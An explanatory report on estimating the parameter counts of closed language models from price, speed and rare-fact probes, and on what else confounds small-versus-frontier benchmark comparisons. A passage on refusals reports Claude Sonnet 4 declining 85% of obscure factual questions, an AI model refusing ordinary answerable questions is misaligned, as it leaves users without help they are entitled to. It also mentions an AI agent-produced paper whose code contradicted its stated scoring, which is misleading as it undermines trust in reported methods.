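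Nobody can check a claim that a small system "matches a model fifty times its size" if the larger model's size is undisclosed. For a seven-billion-parameter system, the claim is true if the closed model has 350 billion parameters, but the ratio is about 14 if it has 100 billion and 500 if it has 3.5 trillion. The test scores would be the same in all three cases. Researchers have tried to estimate the size of closed models from the price and speed of the service, and from how many questions about obscure facts the model answers correctly.

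### Working back from price and speed

Inference economics estimates a model's size from the hardware needed to run it. For every token, a chip has to read the parameters from its memory and do about two operations with each of them. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, written at the research group Epoch AI, gives the time per token for the simplest case, a dense model on one chip:

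time per token = max( pN/B , 2Nb/C )

N is the number of parameters and p the number of bytes per parameter. B is the number of bytes the chip reads per second, C the number of operations it does per second, and b the number of users it serves at once. The chip reads the parameters once per token for the whole group, so adding users doesn't slow generation until the arithmetic takes longer than the reading. Nvidia's H100 reads about 3.3 trillion bytes per second, so a model with eight billion two-byte parameters takes about five milliseconds per token, or about 200 tokens per second for each user.

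Providers generate tokens faster by splitting a model over several chips, but the chips must then exchange partial results in every layer, which takes longer as the number of chips grows. Erdil calculates that the fastest arrangement uses 11 chips for Llama 3 8B and 26 for Llama 3 70B. The shortest possible time per token grows roughly with L^(2/3) × N^(1/3), where L is the number of layers and N is the number of parameters. In dense models, L tends to grow with N^(1/4), so the time grows roughly with the square root of N. Google's PaLM models fit this rule closely. With 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, they took 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. Starting from the smallest, the rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two.

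Reversing the rule gives an estimate of a model's size from its speed. Providers ran Llama 3 8B at about 400 tokens per second, so a dense model running at 100 should have about 8 × (400/100)² = 128 billion parameters, and one running at 50 should have about 512 billion. A twofold error in speed becomes a fourfold error in size. Speed is also partly a commercial choice. Anthropic sells Claude Opus 5 at $25 per million output tokens and offers a faster mode at $50. A provider can run a small model slowly to save money, so speed gives a rough upper limit on a model's size but no lower limit.

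Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, estimated model sizes from speed and price. OpenAI was running GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second for $10 per million output tokens, while GPT-4 Turbo ran at no more than 55 for $30. Erdil calculated the cost of running GPT-4, and scaled-down versions of it, on chips that rent for $3 an hour. A version about an eighth the size of GPT-4 fitted GPT-4o's speed and price, which suggested that GPT-4o has around 200 billion parameters, though Erdil warned that this could easily be off by a factor of two. The same method gave about 400 billion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which ran at 60 tokens per second for $15. Both figures depend on an outside estimate that GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters.

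These estimates from December 2024 are still Epoch AI's best-known size estimates for closed models. Erdil thought it about 80% likely that most next-generation models would be larger than GPT-4. In 2026, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* based its calculation of the cost of running models on Kimi K2.6, an open model whose size is public.

Mixtures of experts complicate the calculation, because the arithmetic depends on active parameters while the reading depends on how many experts the users need between them. If each token uses one in s of the experts, chosen at random, a group of b tokens needs this share of them:

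share read = 1 − (1 − 1/s)ᵇ

Qwen4-35B-A3B runs eight of its 256 experts per token, so s is 32. A token from one user needs 3% of the experts, tokens from ten users together need 27%, and tokens from a hundred need 96%. At the scale of a popular service, the chips read nearly the whole model but use only a small part of it to compute each token. Price and speed therefore depend on both the total and active parameter counts, and an outsider who knows neither count can't separate their effects.

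The profit margin is a larger unknown. Erdil found that companies selling access to open models charged less than twice the cost of renting the chips, presumably because anyone can offer the same model. A closed model has one developer, which can charge more. The forum post *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain* assumes 650 billion active parameters for Claude Opus 4.8, and ten trillion in total, 1.3 trillion of them active, for Anthropic's Mythos 5. At those sizes, Anthropic's gross margins would be 83 to 89%, so customers would pay six to nine times what the service costs to run. An analyst who assumed that Anthropic charged only twice its costs would then overestimate those costs by a factor of three to 4.5, and the size by a similar factor. The post's guesses fit the margins claimed by the research firm SemiAnalysis, but many other pairs of size and margin would fit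 the same prices.

API prices carry some information about model size. In *Estimating the Scale of Closed-Source Large Language Models from API Pricing*, Premoli, Foà and Bertolotti found that, among models of known size, larger ones tend to have higher input prices. But closed models of similar quality can differ widely in price. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Grok 4.5 costs $6 per million output tokens and Claude Opus 4.8 costs $25, although Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, calls Grok 4.5 an "Opus-class model". Epoch AI found that companies also price long prompts differently. OpenAI doubles its input price for GPT-5.6 above 272,000 tokens, while Anthropic charges the same rate at any length.

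### Counting rare facts

Bojie Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, estimates model size from factual knowledge rather than from hardware or prices (*Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, 2026). A model can work out the answer to a sum, but it can only know the year a provincial museum opened if it has stored it. If the museum could plausibly have opened in any of 500 years, storing the right one takes log₂ 500, or about nine bits.

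Experiments that Li cites found that a network can store roughly two to four bits of fact per parameter. One, with invented facts, found about two, and another, with GPT-style models, found about 3.6. At those rates, a museum's opening year, which is about nine bits, takes up between 2.5 and 4.5 parameters, so a model that knows F such facts must have at least 2.5 × F parameters. This lower bound is useless by itself because nobody can count everything a model knows. Even if all of Li's 1,400 questions needed nine bits each, a few thousand parameters could hold the answers.

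The estimates therefore come from comparing closed models with open ones of known size. A few facts appear often on the web and most appear rarely, so larger models remember rarer facts. Li assembled 1,400 questions, 200 in each of seven tiers of obscurity. GPT-5 generated 401 of them, nearly all in the easier tiers, and 557 came from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Another 345 named a computer scientist and asked for the person's research area and one paper, system, institution or co-author linked to them.

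The seven tiers of questions are based on six models of increasing size, from a half-billion-parameter Qwen to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question went into the fourth tier, for example, if the fourth model answered it correctly and the third did not. The seventh tier holds the questions that none of the six answered correctly.

Li tested 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters and fitted a straight line to their scores. In the current version, each tenfold increase in size adds 15.9 percentage points. With the constant that Li's published estimates imply, the line is

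score = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀ N

where N is the number of parameters in billions. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, so log₁₀ N = (0.826 − 0.242) / 0.159 = 3.67 and N is about 4,700 billion, or 4.7 trillion.

The line fits the open models well, with size accounting for 91% of the variation in their scores (R² = 0.91). To test it as an estimator, Li removed one model at a time, refitted the line and predicted the missing model's size. The typical error was a factor of 1.48, and 86% of the predictions were within a factor of three. Some were much further off, such as about 490 billion parameters for Nvidia's Nemotron-70B and about 18 billion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion.

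Li's 90% range extends a factor of 3.2 above and below each estimate. This corresponds to only eight points of score in either direction, because each extra point raises the estimated size by 16%, and five extra points double it.

Among the 41 mixtures of experts, total parameters predicted the score better than active parameters did, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41. This is probably because a network spreads its facts over all its experts, including those idle for any given token. A count of facts therefore estimates how much a closed mixture of experts stores, but is a poor guide to how much arithmetic it does. Ben Sturgeon and Lawrence Chan, who re-ran Li's analysis, think the difference in R² exaggerates the advantage of total parameters. Most of the active counts fall between 10 and 40 billion, and a narrow range lowers R² by itself. In the first version of the study, the typical prediction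 error was a factor of 1.49 with total parameters and 1.69 with active ones.

### The dispute over GPT-5.5

In the first version, published in April 2026, Li estimated that GPT-5.5 has about 9.7 trillion parameters and Claude Opus 4.6 has 5.3 trillion. The figures spread quickly on social media. Sturgeon and Chan then reproduced the results from Li's code and found two problems that changed the estimates.

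The first was in the scoring. A model lost a point for a wrong answer but not for a refusal. Small models guess a lot, so many scored below zero on the hard tiers. Li's code raised those negative scores to zero, although the paper stated that it did not. This lifted the small models and flattened the line, which gained only 14.7 points for each tenfold increase in size, compared with about 28 without the adjustment. On the steeper line, a closed model's lead over the open ones corresponds to far fewer extra parameters.

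Sturgeon and Chan also judged 131 of the 1,400 questions to be ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of those about researchers, because two or more people in the field shared a name. After removing both those questions and the adjustment, they put GPT-5.5 at about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. They warned against treating 1.5 trillion as a confident estimate and took the change in the estimate as evidence that the method is sensitive to small choices.

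Their correction fitted the open models less well overall, with R² falling from 0.917 to 0.815, but it did somewhat better on large models of known size.

| Model | True size | First version | Sturgeon and Chan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,040 billion | 3,121 billion | 680 billion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 589 billion | 564 billion |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 424 billion | 760 billion |
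| Qwen3 235B | 235 billion | 113 billion | 145 billion |

The correction gave closer estimates for three of the four models. The largest error in the table is the first version's threefold overestimate of Kimi K2.5, the model nearest in size to the closed ones. But Kimi K2.5 is also one of the six models used to set the tiers, which raises its score. Four models are too few to settle which scoring is right.

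Li accepted the criticism, adding that an AI agent had produced the paper, code and questions in about four days and that nobody had reviewed them before release. Li then recalculated GPT-5.5's size under ten combinations of scoring rules and calibration models and got estimates from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. The original settings had been chosen because they fitted the open models best, but fit is not enough to choose between the estimates, since one combination with an R² of 0.920 gave 8.3 trillion and another with 0.878 gave 3.1 trillion. Li concluded that the paper should have reported a range and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

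The revised paper does not penalize wrong answers, so the disputed adjustment no longer matters. It also drops 89 ambiguous questions and reports a range with each estimate. Its new estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The original estimate of 9.7 trillion falls within that range, and Sturgeon and Chan's estimate is almost exactly at its lower end.

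Suppose a seven-billion-parameter model with a memory matched GPT-5.5 on some test. The table gives the size ratio under each analysis.

| Analysis | Estimated size of GPT-5.5 | 90% range | Ratio to a 7-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, April 2026 | 9.7 trillion | 3.2 to 29 trillion | 1,400 (460 to 4,100) |
| Sturgeon and Chan | 1.5 trillion | 256 billion to 8.3 trillion | 210 (37 to 1,190) |
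| Revised version | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion | 670 (210 to 2,200) |

Sturgeon and Chan's range alone is wide enough to support a headline ratio of either 37 or 1,190. Counting active parameters widens the uncertainty further. According to the forum post, most large open models have about 50 billion active parameters. If GPT-5.5 resembled them, it would have about seven times as many active parameters as a dense seven-billion-parameter model. If it instead activated an eighth of 4.7 trillion parameters, roughly the share the post assumes for Mythos 5, the ratio would be 84.

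### What lowers or raises the estimates

Li's test counts refusals as wrong answers, according to *IKP*, Stanford AIMS Lab's entry for the test in a database of benchmarks. A model that declines to answer therefore gets no credit for a fact it may know. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. In the fifth tier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85%. On Li's line, the overall scores correspond to about 1.1 trillion and 49 billion parameters. Anthropic is unlikely to have shrunk the model by a factor of 22 between the two releases, so most of the gap probably comes from the newer model refusing more often.

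Li therefore treats the estimates for models that often refuse as lower bounds. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.8 is 236 billion parameters, with a range of 74 to 753 billion. The forum post's guess of 650 billion active parameters is near the top of that range, and the total would be higher. If the post is roughly right, refusals have made Li's estimate for this model far too low.

Reasoning before answering also changes the score, although it adds no parameters. In 30 pairs of the same model with and without written reasoning, reasoning raised the score by an average of 2.3 points. But DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 17.3 points, which multiplies its estimated size by 12, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 11 points, which divides its estimated size by almost five. Li reports the higher-scoring version of each model, which is sensible for a test of what a model has stored, but these cases suggest that the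 threefold band is too narrow for some models.

The largest estimates have two further weaknesses. At the top of the scale, Li's fit includes open models of only two sizes, about 1 and 1.6 trillion parameters, so any larger estimate is an extrapolation. Li also used Gemini 3.1 Pro to help determine which questions were hard, which inflates that model's score. The first version put Gemini 3.1 Pro at about 41 trillion parameters, but Li now leaves the Gemini 3 models out of the estimates.

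A lookup table inside a closed model would be almost impossible to detect. Reading a table like Qwen4's takes so little computation that neither price nor speed would reveal it. Testing how many facts the model knows might detect some of the table's contents, but it could not show whether the parameters were in a table or in experts. It might not detect much, either, since recall of obscure facts barely changed when Cheng and colleagues replaced experts with a table.

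A hidden text search would have the opposite effect and make a model look much larger than it is. On a test like Li's, the 382-million-parameter network with a database that beat Llama 3.1 8B on obscure questions would look more than 20 times its real size. Li doubts that the closed models were searching, because none answered more than about 28% of the hardest tier, but this evidence is indirect. When a small model with a memory is compared with a large closed model, the large model may have a memory too.

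### Disclosures and rumours

IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* reports that Musk told investors Grok 5 would have six trillion parameters, double the size of Grok 3 and Grok 4, which implies three trillion for each older model. Li's revised estimates are 2.1 trillion for Grok 3 and 2.0 trillion for Grok 4, about a third too low but well within the bands. This is a rare check of Li's method against closed models, and the method did reasonably well.

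Anthropic has disclosed less. Its February 2026 risk report reportedly discusses protecting "multi-terabyte" model weights. Two terabytes would hold one trillion parameters at two bytes each, or two trillion at one byte, so at least one Anthropic model probably has a trillion parameters or more. The forum post's figure of ten trillion for Mythos 5 is much higher. Li's range for Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, is 1.1 to 11.2 trillion, which doesn't rule it out.

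Reports about OpenAI's models are weaker. In August 2026, before the release of GPT-6, Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布* repeated a rumour that the model had ten trillion parameters. The article relied on leakers and cited no confirmation from OpenAI. It also put "Spud", the reported codename of GPT-5.5, at about four trillion. That is close to Li's revised estimate, but the rumour may have drawn on the same public guesswork.

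TMTPost's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里*, published the same month, also calls GPT-6's ten trillion parameters a rumour. It estimates eight trillion for Mythos 5 but wrongly names OpenAI as the developer, which is a reason to distrust the number. For two Chinese models, it gives 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3 and 3.5 trillion for Qwen 3.8. Open models of that size would help Li's method by replacing part of the extrapolation above 1.6 trillion with measurements.

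## What else differs between a small open model and a closed frontier model?

A small open model and a closed frontier model differ in release date, training text, computation per answer and the software that runs them, as well as size. In examples from 2026, several of these differences changed scores by five to eleven points. Replacing some of a model's experts with a lookup table raised Engram's reasoning scores by two to five points and barely raised Alibaba's. If a small model with a memory ties with a large closed one, the memory may therefore have contributed little to the result.

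### Release date and training recipe

Developers fit more ability into the same number of parameters each year by improving the training text, the training stages and the network's design. According to the Densing Law, capability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months, so a model should perform like one from a year earlier with about 11 times as many parameters (2^(12/3.5)).

Li illustrates the law with a seven-billion-parameter model from 2026 that matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on reasoning tasks. That is a tenfold reduction in size in about three years, whereas doubling every 3.5 months would give a reduction of more than 1,000-fold. Perhaps a small model could have reached that score long before 2026. The tests may also understate progress, because a model that already answers nearly every question correctly has little room to improve. So the 3.5 months is a rough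 figure at best.

Factual knowledge doesn't follow the Densing Law. Li estimated how scores on obscure factual questions changed over time, using 100 open models with known release dates. Scores rose by 0.13 points a month, with a 95% range from −0.04 to 0.33, while the law predicts 1.29.

Li explains the difference by dividing a network's N parameters according to what they do:

N = N_fact + N_proc + N_ling

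The three terms are the parameters that hold facts, those that hold procedures (such as reasoning and following instructions) and those that hold command of language. A better recipe can shrink the last two, but each fact still takes up a few bits. Suppose a seven-billion-parameter network uses four billion for facts and three billion for everything else. Even if a new recipe freed all three billion for facts, the room for facts would grow only to 1.75 times its original size, which is worth 3.9 points on Li's line. Real networks don't divide so neatly, but the example shows why better recipes improve recall so little.

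A newer small model with a store of facts can therefore match an older large model because its training recipe improves its reasoning and the store supplies the facts. Headlines about memory wrongly attribute both to the store.

Two Alibaba models show how much the training recipe can change scores at a fixed size. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B came out on 24 February 2026 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 16 April, according to LM Market Cap's *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-UD-Q4_K_S.gguf*. Both names indicate 35 billion total parameters and 3 billion active ones. The scores below come from Alibaba Cloud. Terminal-Bench measures how well a model completes tasks through a computer's command line, and the SWE-bench tests measure how well it fixes problems in real software projects.

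| Test | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 40.5 | 51.5 | +11.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 60.3 | 67.2 | +6.9 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 44.6 | 49.5 | +4.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 70.0 | 73.4 | +3.4 |

Qwen3.6 gained 3 to 11 points over its predecessor in 51 days without a lookup table. Qwen4-35B-A3B, which has one, followed nearly eight months later. The difference between their scores therefore reflects other improvements made in those months as well as any effect of the table.

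A developer can also change the architecture and the training at the same time, and outsiders then cannot separate their effects. According to 凤凰网科技's *阿里发布Qwen3.8-Flash，开源下一代Qwen4模型架构雏形* (2026), a Chinese news report, Qwen3.8-Flash, before any training as an assistant, beat Qwen3.7-Plus, a model three times its size, on science questions, GSM8K and coding. Alibaba said it had overhauled both the architecture and the training, and that training had cost nearly 90% less. The new architecture included the lookup table, but the Qwen team's own experiments suggest that the table probably explains little of how the smaller model beat one three times its size.

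The choice of comparison model also matters. Alibaba mostly compared its finished model with Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 9.1 points lower on SWE-bench Pro. Anthropic's newer Opus 4.8 had been available for about three months by then, and Alibaba said only that its model came close to it.

A model's rank can also fall over time even if the model doesn't change. The hosted version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B ranked 28th of 165 models on a broad capability index when it came out in February 2026. Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)* now lists it 106th of 248, with a score of 144, compared with 173 for the top model.

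The models' release dates can also differ, which gives the newer model an advantage. Memory3 had this advantage over the older and larger Falcon-40B. The closed model has it when researchers build on an old open family, as Wei and colleagues did with Pythia. A Pythia model with a memory would rely on training methods three years older than those of any closed model released in 2026.

### Training text and distillation

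The amount of text a model trains on affects what it knows, separately from its size. Li cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data. A large company can make more passes over more text, which favours the closed model on recall. Filtering the text can favour either side, and better text presumably explains how RETRO's plain control network matched GPT-3. Outsiders don't know the amount or mixture of text used to train most closed models, so they cannot correct for the difference.

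Much of the newer training text is synthetic, meaning a model wrote it. In distillation, a smaller model, the student, learns from text or predictions produced by a stronger model, the teacher. A developer with full access to the teacher can train the student on its probabilities for every next token, much as Memory Decoder trains on the votes of retrieved neighbours. A closed service usually returns only text, so the student learns by ordinary next-token training on the teacher's answers and worked solutions.

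Worked solutions are particularly useful to a small model. Ruis and colleagues found that documents demonstrating a procedure had the most influence on a model's answers to arithmetic problems, and a teacher model can write any number of them. Distillation should therefore transfer reasoning better than recall, since the student must still store each obscure fact in its own parameters. A student's tie with its teacher on mathematics is stronger evidence about how well the teacher's methods compress than about the student's memory or architecture.

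Detecting distillation from outside is difficult. According to Li, one published method needs the student's weights and access to the teacher. Another uses the pattern of experts that a mixture-of-experts model activates, which can survive distillation, and detects more than 94% of cases. Li's own approach compares wrong answers, because two models that often give the same invented answer probably have a common source. If two models guessed at random among 500 plausible years for a provincial museum's opening, they would give the same wrong year about once in 500 tries.

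However, real guesses cluster around likely dates, and both models may have read the same mistaken web page. Li uses the comparison mainly to tell apart versions that share weights, versions that differ only in later training, and models trained from scratch. None of these methods measures how many points distillation added to a score. To find that, a developer would have to train the same student with and without the teacher's text and publish both results.

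### Contamination

Contamination means that a test's questions or answers were in the training text. A contaminated model can recall a solution and appear to reason its way to it. Memorising a test takes so little capacity that even a small model has room for it. If each of 113 programming tasks had a ten-kilobyte solution, the solutions would total about nine million bits, which would fit into 4.5 million parameters at two bits per parameter.

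Test designers try to prevent this by writing new tasks. DeepSWE, Datacurve's test of long programming tasks, has 113 tasks across 91 open-source projects and five programming languages. According to Epoch AI, Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so the solutions should not have reached the public code that models train on. The models also work without internet access. Developers can still train models on similar tasks after the test is released, and developers of newer models have had more time to do so.

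Other designers remove tasks later. Terminal-Bench dropped eight tasks for version 4.0, including two whose solutions had become public and two that every current model from the leading families solved in all five attempts. Li left machine-learning researchers out of the factual test for a related reason. Their work makes up so much of leading models' training text that questions about them would overstate what those models know in general.

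Models that score similarly on an old test can differ much more on a newer one. With both models running in Anthropic's own software, Claude Fable 5 leads Claude Opus 4.8 by 4.9 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where both score around 80. On version 3.0, Terminal-Bench reports 33.8 for Fable 5 and 21.1 for Opus 4.8, a gap of 12.7 points, which means Fable 5 solves 1.6 times as many tasks.

The new tasks are also harder, so the fall of 50 to 60 points does not measure contamination. Measuring it requires new questions as difficult as the old ones. The experiments that come closest to this changed the answer options or the place names in existing questions.

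When leading models score close together on an old test, a small model can come close to all of them. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) lists eight leading models between 81.3 and 87.6. A small model that scored 80 there would seem to nearly match them, but it might fall far behind on a harder test.

### Thinking, repeated attempts and software

A reasoning model's score depends on how much computation it uses on each question. On DeepSWE v1.1, a model that Anthropic tested in July 2026 scored 57.7 at low effort and 68.8 at maximum effort, according to *DeepSWE 1.1* on LLM Reference, a site that collects published scores. That 11-point difference is as large as the one between the two Qwen releases. A fair comparison therefore has to hold effort constant, or at least report it.

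Even at maximum effort, models spend very different amounts. A copy of the June 2026 leaderboard in theanonymousone's *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models* (2026) gives these figures per task:

| Model and setting | Score | Output tokens | Steps | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, maximum | 70% ± 4 | 119,000 | 88 | $21.63 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 67% ± 6 | 46,000 | 82 | $7.23 |

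Claude Fable 5 wrote 2.6 times as many tokens and cost three times as much, and its three-point lead was smaller than either margin of error. Using more tokens doesn't always cost more. In the runs by Vals AI on Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-6 Sol scored 83.2, used 615,000 tokens and cost $0.37 per task, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 85.0, used 257,000 tokens and cost $3.07.

A system can also use more computation by making several attempts at a task or running several copies of the model together. OpenAI's multi-agent version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.9 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 88.8 for the same model working alone, according to R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026). That 3.1-point gain removes more than a quarter of the failures.

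Repeated attempts could help a small model most, because each attempt is cheap. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 60% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 84% with two attempts and 94% with three. These figures are upper limits because they assume that the user can reliably pick out the correct attempt and that attempts are independent. Good automatic checks may identify the correct attempt in a programming project, but a legal question has no such checks. If a model always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the others, a hundred attempts still give 60%. DeepSWE's published scores avoid both problems by counting the share of single attempts that succeed, averaged over four runs of the whole test.

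The software around the model, called a harness, also affects the result. It controls what the model sees, which tools it can use, and what happens when a command fails. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard includes the same models in their makers' own harnesses and in Terminus 2, a harness from the Terminal-Bench team. The last two columns give figures that OpenAI and Anthropic reported and R&D World collected.

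| Model | Maker's harness | Terminus 2 | OpenAI's figure | Anthropic's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4 | 78.2 | 88.0 | none |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1 | 80.4 | 83.4 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9 | not given | 78.9 | 82.7 |

GPT-5.5's three scores span almost ten points. It leads Fable 5 by 0.3 points when each model runs in its maker's harness and trails it by 2.2 points when both run in Terminus 2, though both gaps are within the margins of error. GPT-5.5 leads Opus 4.8 by 9.1 points in OpenAI's figures, but by 4.5 points on the public leaderboard with each model in its maker's harness.

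Harnesses usually favour closed models, because the developers of those models build the model and the harness together and sell them as one product. But a developer of an open model can try several harnesses and report the best result. According to LLM Reference, Alibaba's figure for Qwen3.8-Flash on DeepSWE is the higher of its results in two harnesses. Developers also set different limits on how much text a model may use. Alibaba allowed Qwen3.8-Flash 256,000 tokens, and the Chinese company MiniMax allowed its own model 512,000.

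### Specialisation

After pretraining, a developer can train a model mostly on one kind of work, such as repairing software. This raises scores on tests of that work and may lower scores on other tests. Li cites research that found models lose some stored facts in successive rounds of later training. A small specialised model can then match a general one on the test that suits it. Similarly, the biology memory in Wei and colleagues' work beat a much larger network on biology but lost to it on law and finance.

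A model can be much stronger at programming than at other work, as Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, shows. Kimi K3 is not small, so the comparison concerns specialisation, not size. Datacurve measured it at 68.5 on DeepSWE, level with Claude Fable 5 at 70 ± 4 in the same harness. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which consists of 70 tasks from scientists' own research, Fable 5 solved 15 tasks (21.4%) and Kimi K3 solved five (7.1%), again in a shared harness.

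OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna has an even wider gap. OpenAI reports a score of 84.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, slightly above Fable 5's, but Luna solved only 3.3% of the science tasks, less than a sixth of Fable 5's share. Here the two models ran in different harnesses, which might explain a few points but hardly a sixfold difference. With so few tasks solved, the exact ratios are unreliable.

The science tasks may also simply be harder, and harder tests widen the gaps between models' scores even when no model has specialised. Either way, a tie on one programming test is weak evidence of a tie in general.

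### Qwen4 against the closed models

Alibaba released the parameters of Qwen4-35B-A3B, a model intended for local use, coding and long texts, on 4 December 2026, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). Unsloth reports that it scored 61.8 on DeepSWE v1.1 and 21.2 on Terminal-Bench 4.1, but doesn't name the harness or the effort level.

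That puts Qwen4 close to the best closed models on DeepSWE. The other models' scores in the table come from LLM Reference, except GPT-5.5's, which is from the June leaderboard.

| Model | Score on DeepSWE v1.1 | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 77.9 | Google |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.3 | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1 | Datacurve |
| GPT-5.5 | 67 ± 6 | Datacurve |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | 61.8 | not stated |
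| Qwen3.8-Flash | 58.7 | Alibaba |

Qwen4 solved about 70 of the 113 tasks and GPT-6 Astra about 84. Qwen4's score of 61.8 falls within the margin of error for GPT-5.5, which Li now estimates has 4.7 trillion parameters, more than 100 times Qwen4's 35 billion. The model that Anthropic tested at different effort settings scored 57.7 at one and 68.8 at another, so whether Qwen4 beats it depends on the setting.

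The results on Terminal-Bench are very different. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0* gives 65.2 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 64.1 for GPT-6.2 Astra, about three times Qwen4's 21.2. The highest score, 67.2, belongs to Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model, so being open is not a handicap in itself. The comparison is not exact, because these scores are on version 4.0 and Qwen4's is on 4.1. A revision as large as the last one, which dropped eight tasks and repaired 19, could move scores by a few points but is unlikely to explain a gap of 43.

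The contents of the two tests offer a better explanation. DeepSWE consists entirely of programming in existing projects, the kind of work Alibaba built Qwen4 for. Since version 3.0, Terminal-Bench has also covered chip designs, formal proofs, engineering drawings, musical scores and business decisions. Those tasks need broader knowledge, and a model with 57.5 billion parameters in total has less room for it. The tasks may also require longer chains of correct steps, and we can't separate the two causes from the scores alone.

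The DeepSWE comparison with GPT-6 Astra leaves several other differences uncontrolled.

| Difference | Qwen4-35B-A3B | GPT-6 Astra | Which model it probably favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | released December 2026 | tested September 2026 | Qwen4 |
| Purpose | coding and vision | general use | Qwen4, on this test |
| Harness | not stated | mini-SWE-agent, the standard one | Qwen4, if Alibaba again reported the better of two |
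| Effort | not stated | extra high, its best-scoring setting | GPT-6 Astra, unless Qwen4 also ran at its highest |
| Stored parameters | 57.5 billion | undisclosed | GPT-6 Astra |

Comparing Qwen4 with Qwen3.8-Flash removes some of these problems, because both come from Alibaba and both have lookup tables. Qwen4 scored 3.1 points higher with about a third of the stored parameters, only 100 days later. The margin is small for a test of 113 tasks, but even a tie would be a large improvement in efficiency. Having a table cannot explain that improvement.

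We don't know how much Qwen4's own table contributes to either score. If it adds five points on DeepSWE, about what the Qwen team gained on mathematics by adding a table, Qwen4 would have scored about 57 without it. That would still leave it much closer to GPT-6 Astra than it is on Terminal-Bench. To measure the table's contribution, Alibaba would have to train a second Qwen4 on the same text without the table, then run both models in the same harness at the same effort.
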